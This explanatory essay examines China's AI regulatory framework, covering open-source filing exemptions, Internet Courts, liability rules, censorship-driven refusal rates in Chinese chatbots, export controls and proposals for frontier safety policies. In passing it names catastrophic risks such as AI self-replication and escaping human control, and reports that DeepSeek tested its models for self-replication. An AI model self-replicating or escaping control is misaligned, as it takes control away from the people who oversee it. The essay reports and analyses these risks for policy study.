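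Chinese companies have released many open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Alibaba alone released more than 100 from its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The law was only one influence. China's 14th Five-Year Plan had already made open source part of national digital strategy. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) judge that government support played a "substantial role" in the success of these models without being the only cause. It is hard to tell how much the legal exemptions contributed.

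### The six pillars

Published accounts of the article describe exemptions for open-source models and research, fast courts, tighter oversight and the gradual release of products. Xinhua calls the courts the third pillar and gradual release the sixth, but does not number the others.

Under the exemptions, developers do not have to file with the regulator if they post a model on GitHub or Hugging Face, two websites for sharing code and models, or if they use a model only for academic work.

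The third pillar is the Internet Courts, which handle disputes over new technologies. Zhu and his co-authors credit them with making the law efficient. Quick judgments are useful in a country with no AI statute because they show companies what the general law requires of them, but the courts still need a rule to apply. In June 2026, *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the growing number of cases had increased calls for a comprehensive legal framework.

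The Supreme People's Court has since supplied part of one. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a court Opinion under which the provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it is at fault. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe. The standard is harsher for AI with a physical body, such as a robot.

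Oversight is the least finished of the pillars. Xinhua describes China as "exploring" both stricter governance of AI use in research, to protect research integrity, and a mandatory ethics review for certain high-risk AI activities. The review would narrow the research exemption in practice, since a university laboratory exempt from the filing duty could still have to submit a risky project to an ethics committee.

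Gradual release means moving a product from closed tests to real-world use in steps, as China did with driverless cars. A later paper that Zhu co-wrote describes the pillar slightly differently, as the phasing-in of new *rules*. China phased in both the cars and the rules for them. The method depends on being able to stop a release. A city can suspend a test permit after an accident, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so this pillar offers little protection against a dangerous model that a laboratory has released under the open-source exemption.

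### Who has to file

By the article's account, a Shanghai laboratory that trains a language model and posts the weights on Hugging Face would have nothing to file if it had no app or website where the Chinese public could use the model. This is because the Interim Measures cover public services "rather than internal research and use", in the words of *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

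The laboratory then plans to open a chatbot running on the same model to the public in China. Before launch, it must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC if the chatbot can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which a general-purpose chatbot almost certainly can. These requirements apply because the laboratory would now be providing a public service.

| What happens | Who must file? | Why |
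|---|---|---|
| The laboratory only posts weights on Hugging Face | Nobody | It runs no public service in China |
| The laboratory uses the model only for academic research | Nobody | It runs no public service in China |
| The laboratory also runs a public chatbot in China | The laboratory, for the chatbot | It now provides a service that can influence the public |
| Another company builds a public chatbot in China on the posted weights | That company | It provides the service, even though it did not train the model |

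*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the later paper that Zhu co-wrote, sets out the steps for preparing the chatbot under a national standard from April 2025. The company needs documents showing that its training data complied with the rules, that it followed the rules for labelling data, and that it has a plan for monitoring the service. The model must then pass tests for 31 risks, which range from banned content to discrimination and unreliable service.

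The exemption covers only filing, so a laboratory that only posts weights must still obey copyright, data and criminal law. It also depends on the interpretation that a download is not a service. That interpretation is sensible, although posting a model for the whole world is hardly "internal" use. A written exemption would give developers more certainty, because an agency can change its interpretation more easily than a legislature can repeal a statute.

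The EU's open-source exemption is narrower because it excludes models that pose a systemic risk. The Chinese exemption, as Xinhua reports it, has no cut-off for powerful models, so the most capable open models get the same relief from filing as small ones.

According to AI Safety in China, Zhu and his co-authors noted the possibility of "extreme risks" from the misuse of open-source models and suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, the most capable ones. They also urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" in showing that such systems are safe. No published account of the article gives a threshold for when this caution should begin.

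According to Zhang and colleagues, a Concordia AI survey found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek, where one of the *Science* authors works, had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it had not disclosed the evaluations.

### Content control and catastrophic risk

Whether China has kept safety risks under control depends on which risks are counted. Its binding rules for generative AI focus on content. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans, among other things, content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) regard the country's AI regulations as an extension of its censorship.

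Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 3%. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which is evidence against weaker technology as the main explanation. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the Chinese models, was the only one of them released before the Interim Measures took effect, though its academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot establish that regulation caused the refusals.

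They also write that the Measures require government approval of all Chinese language models before release. This is too broad, because Article 17, which they quote, covers only public services that can influence opinion. A laboratory that only publishes a model's weights does not need approval. Still, a company that publishes the same model it uses in its Chinese chatbot may well pass the chatbot's refusals on to users abroad.

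Catastrophic risks, such as AI helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control, get much less attention in binding law. Zhang and colleagues write that China's current measures "primarily target content-level and security-related harms". Catastrophic risk appears mainly in non-binding documents like the AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. An early draft of the national standard, from February 2024, did call for providers to pay attention to AI that could replicate itself, write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

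This paper, published in June 2026, is the closest Zhu has come to a reply. He is the fifth of its six authors, and the four listed before him are credited with equal contributions, so the proposal is probably not mainly his. The paper recommends frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to test for dangerous capabilities and to take set precautions if a model has them. For example, a company might promise to pause deployment of any model that gave serious help with a biological weapon. Regulators would approve a service for the registry only if its developer had such a policy and the model had passed tests for catastrophic risk.

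That would strengthen the chatbot rules but would not cover a laboratory that only publishes model weights, because such a laboratory never applies to the registry. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a future AI law could impose the duty directly on frontier developers, which could cover open releases. Covering those releases is a better reason for a statute than tidying up the existing rules.

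### From openness to enforceable limits

Zhu and his co-authors want an open future for AI partly for its economic value and partly for safety. Xinhua quotes them as arguing that in-depth global cooperation requires openness, and that national institutions and international governance need such cooperation to enforce standards against "recklessness and misuse" by frontier AI. If they are right, closing AI off would prevent enforceable limits, but openness alone would not be enough to produce them.

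The authors' claim that cooperation has always needed openness is doubtful. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on arms control while keeping their weapon designs secret. They needed only enough information to check compliance. For AI, the equivalent would be sharing safety tests and incident reports, which companies can do without publishing their models. Zhang and colleagues cite an observation that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations have moved closer to American and British ones and use shared methods. Open weights help because foreign researchers can test a Chinese model without asking permission, but they also let anyone misuse it.

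The link between cooperation and national institutions is even weaker. California has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks since January 2026, and New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Both states passed these laws without waiting for a deal with China. Cooperation matters more for international limits, because a country that restrains only its own labs may fear that rivals will overtake them.

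Openness had not led to that cooperation by the time the article came out. In September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released its best-known open model, the White House science official Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI.

Governments willing to cooperate would still have to agree on what to limit. In July 2026 Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" in a public speech, his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. But Chinese policy also uses "controllability" to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It was unclear whether China's leaders were worried about AI systems acting against human intentions, so governments could agree to a joint statement on "control" and still differ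 widely on what it meant.

The article makes only a modest suggestion for starting a global dialogue, describing a solution that promotes both openness and innovation as the "most workable lowest common denominator", according to *China’s New AI Model Highlights Unique Ecosystem Built on Tech Sharing* (2026), a Global Times article. That might get countries talking, but an agreement to share technology doesn't settle what developers must not do with it. Leading American companies also keep their best models closed, so openness is not obviously common ground.

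### Whether China will stay open

The argument also depends on China keeping its models open. Meinhardt and colleagues warned in December 2025 that there was "no guarantee" state support would continue, and the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy shows that the government has changed course sharply before.

By July 2026, Chinese officials were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The Next Web reported in *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* that the limits would also cover open-weight models. Shen (2026) wrote in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts expected rules to tighten as Chinese models caught up with the frontier.

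In the same month, Xi publicly encouraged open source. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that the speech also called for security and controllability, and concludes that China had not yet decided how to balance these goals. In October the government proposed new export controls. It was not yet stopping the flow of models but was "making clear that it can", according to The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026).

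Export controls could require the laboratory on Hugging Face to get permission before posting its weights where foreigners can download them, even if it still had nothing to file with the CAC. The exemption that Zhu and his co-authors praise would then help frontier laboratories much less.

Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons. Thorbecke (2026) described Alibaba's move away from openness in April as a way to charge for its most advanced models and escape a price war. ByteDance had always kept its models closed.

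### A "ready-made blueprint"

Zhu made a bolder claim to Xinhua than in any quoted passage of the article, saying that China's framework and the principles behind it could offer "Chinese wisdom and a ready-made blueprint" for the global governance of AI.

China has more experience regulating AI than most countries. Among the regimes that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares, only China's has introduced rules for each new wave of AI as it appeared. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* cites China's extensive framework to challenge the idea that global governance must start with rules from the United States and its allies. A government that wants to act quickly could learn from China's record.

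The description "ready-made" is hard to reconcile with the article, though, because Zhang and colleagues summarise it as calling for a consolidated AI law to make the rules clearer and more consistent. In October 2026 Caixin reported that companies objected to duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch, and that small firms found the burden heavy. The *Science* article expected China's system to become better balanced by taking in more ideas from abroad.

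Some parts of China's system would be easier to copy than others. Another country could adopt the distinction between publishing a model and running a service, or set up specialised courts. It could also copy the registry, but it would have to decide what the security assessment should test. A democracy would not want China's political content rules, though a government eager to control speech might find them the most attractive part. Neither could copy binding tests for catastrophic risk, because China has not yet adopted any.

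Zhu has not publicly answered the criticism of the blueprint claim, as far as the record shows. In the May 2026 Global Times article, he praised Chinese open models for their performance, openness, supporting tools, wide use and permissive licences. Many use the MIT License, which puts few restrictions on what people do with a model. That makes the models useful to developers around the world, but gives a model's creator little legal basis to object to misuse.
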